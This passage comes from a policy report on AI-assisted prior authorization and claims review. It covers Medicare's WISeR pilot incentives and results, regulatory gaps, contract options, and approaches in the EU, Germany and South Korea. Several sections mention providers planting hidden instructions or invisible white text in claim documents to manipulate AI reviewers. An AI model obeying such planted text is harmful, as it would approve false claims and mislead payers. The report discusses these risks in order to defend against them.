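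CMS built in several safeguards. A clinician must review every refusal, the company loses its payment for a case if the provider wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. But the reduction is only 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. In the example, a 10% cut costs the company $6,790, which it could recover with about 78 more refusals that stand.

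The formula also gives the company a reason to look for manipulation by providers. The company loses its fee when a forged finding or a hidden instruction wins approval for a request, but it loses just as much when it approves an honest one.

### How the pilot has gone

The first months went badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. In Arizona, the company had not sent decision letters to providers or patients. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed the problems.

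Some of the failures favoured providers. According to EFF, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request until the software was ready. During that period, nobody would have needed to mislead the software to get a request approved.

EFF's records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. In Texas, the company first approved 62% of requests, which rose to 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis that AASM cites. Human reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the initial refusals. The approval rate in Medicare Advantage is about 92%, but a lower rate is expected in WISeR because it covers only services that CMS chose on suspicion of waste.

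Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

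Levin-Scherz (2026) notes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that the use of untargeted services did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall in use of targeted services. Levin-Scherz adds that the data include patients outside Medicare. The pilot did not apply to them, so the fall among the patients it covered may have been larger. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, or separate the effect of AI from that of the paperwork and delay. An engineer quoted anonymously in Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions and that AI plays little part in them.

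The pilot may not last until 2031. In May 2026 GAO found that CMS should have submitted the launch notice to Congress before starting the pilot. In July the Senate rejected a motion to take up a repeal, 46 to 50. A House committee had approved a spending bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. The government is instead running on a temporary funding law that expires on 11 December 2026.

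### What the rules leave out

The table compares the rules with the manipulations described in earlier sections.

| Rule | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | Tests with manipulated inputs | Providers' coding software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | Covered | Not covered | Not required | Not covered |
| State laws on medical review | Covered | Only where a state requires checks of accuracy | Not required | Not covered |
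| Commissioners' bulletin | Covered | Only through general controls | Regulators may ask about testing of any kind | Not covered |
| ERISA | Covered | Only through the general duty to run the plan prudently | Not required | Not covered |
| WISeR's terms | Covered | Covered by audits of decisions | Not required | Not covered |

WISeR comes closest to a rule on wrongful approvals. CMS audits whether the companies' decisions follow Medicare's coverage criteria and names improper payments as one of the harms of poor review. A high rate of wrong approvals or denials can therefore reduce a company's pay. But the audits check ordinary requests and would catch a manipulated one only by chance. The companies must also report any security incident within an hour, though CMS does not say whether hidden white text in a request letter counts as one.

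Requiring a professional for every denial may encourage insurers to let software approve requests on its own, so a provider would only have to get a false request past the software.

None of these rules covers providers' coding software. Federal certification standards do require some health records software to disclose information about its AI, but KFF notes that a recent proposal would drop requirements on AI data sources and audit reporting.

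### Whether payers should have to test for manipulation

The main argument against a new duty is that payers already have a motive to prevent wrongful approvals. An insurer that wrongly approves a $30,000 operation loses $30,000, while a patient it wrongly refuses has little power to investigate its software. Regulators with few technical staff can therefore do more good by protecting patients. Mello and colleagues take this view when they ask insurers to apply the highest scrutiny to tools that could falsely mark a request as not approvable.

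The argument is weaker when the company deciding claims is spending someone else's money. An administrator that processes claims for a self-funded employer usually earns a fee, while the employer pays for wrongful approvals and rarely has the means to test the administrator's software. A duty to test would help more there than at an insurer that pays claims from its own funds.

Another objection is the amount of work involved. Mello and colleagues mention one large insurer with 1,000 AI tools, more than any team could examine closely. A regulator could limit the duty to tools that read providers' documents and can trigger payment without human involvement. Nobody has yet confirmed a hidden instruction in a real claim file, so a broad programme of tests would be hard to justify on current evidence.

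A badly written duty to detect hidden instructions could also hurt honest patients. Suppose 10 of 100,000 requests contain a hidden instruction, and a detector finds all 10 but also flags 1% of the rest. If the insurer refuses all of the roughly 1,010 flagged requests, it wrongly denies care to about 1,000 people to stop 10 frauds. A sensible rule would require a person to read each flagged request and forbid the insurer from treating the flag as a reason to refuse it.

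Supporters of a duty to test providers' software can point out that one faulty prompt can add the same false code to thousands of claims, and that a payer cannot see the prompt. Opponents can reply that a provider is already responsible for each claim it submits, and that a small clinic has no staff to test a vendor's product. The clinic's lack of staff is an argument for putting the duty on the vendor, which already holds the logs.

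### What payers can write into contracts

Insurers can act without waiting for regulators, because most providers sign contracts with the insurers they bill. These contracts usually let the insurer ask for charts, audit paid claims and take back overpayments within a set period.

Insurers can also define a diagnosis. UnitedHealthcare, for example, announced that from 2019 it would judge sepsis claims by a newer, narrower definition than the one many hospitals used. Such a definition limits what a coding program can gain from a single laboratory value. An insurer could do the same for acute blood loss anemia by requiring a minimum fall in hemoglobin and a record of treatment. Patients and hospitals bear the cost in borderline cases, where a doctor may reasonably have treated someone who misses the cutoff.

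A contract could also address AI directly by requiring a hospital to disclose its coding software, log which of the software's suggestions were accepted or rejected, or supply a note's edit history when an auditor asks. It could ban text that a person reading the page cannot see, except for the searchable layer that scanners add. Contracts between insurers and hospitals are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many contain such terms. A large hospital system can refuse these terms or demand the same disclosures about the insurer's software, while a small practice usually has to accept the contract as written.

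### Europe, Germany and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming specific attacks. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk and requires developers of those systems to take appropriate measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. This duty applies whether the error would help or harm the patient, so it covers wrongful approvals.

Whether the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems covers claims review depends on who runs the system. The list includes software that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to decide whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, including health care. For private health insurance, it names pricing and risk assessment but not claims review. It does not name hospital billing software either. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the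 European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the systems on this list.

Germany limits how many hospital bills insurers can have checked, instead of regulating the software. Its hospitals also bill by diagnosis-related group, and an insurer that doubts a bill sends it to the Medical Service, a separate body that reviews the chart. Under rules that took full effect in 2022, an insurer can usually have only 5% to 15% of a hospital's bills reviewed each quarter. The limit is higher when reviewers have found more of the hospital's earlier bills to be wrong. A hospital with a poor record also pays a surcharge of 25% or 50% of the overcharge. The surcharge is capped at a tenth of the corrected bill but is never less than €300.

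If reviewers cut a bill from €10,000 to €8,000 at a hospital in the worst group, the surcharge would be half the €2,000 overcharge, or €1,000, but the cap lowers it to €800. The hospital therefore pays back €2,800. Such an overcharge would still be profitable on average unless reviewers caught more than 71% of them. The surcharge alone is therefore a weak deterrent when reviewers see 15% of bills, though a bad record also leads to more reviews.

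In South Korea, one public agency, the Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service, checks more than a billion claims a year, and a separate public insurer pays them. The agency sees nearly every provider's billing, so it can compare a clinic with all its peers. A US insurer cannot do this because it covers only a fraction of each clinic's patients. Unlike the companies in WISeR, the agency does not earn a share of the amounts it denies. But because there is only one reviewer, a provider who learns how to satisfy the agency's software can use the same method on every claim.
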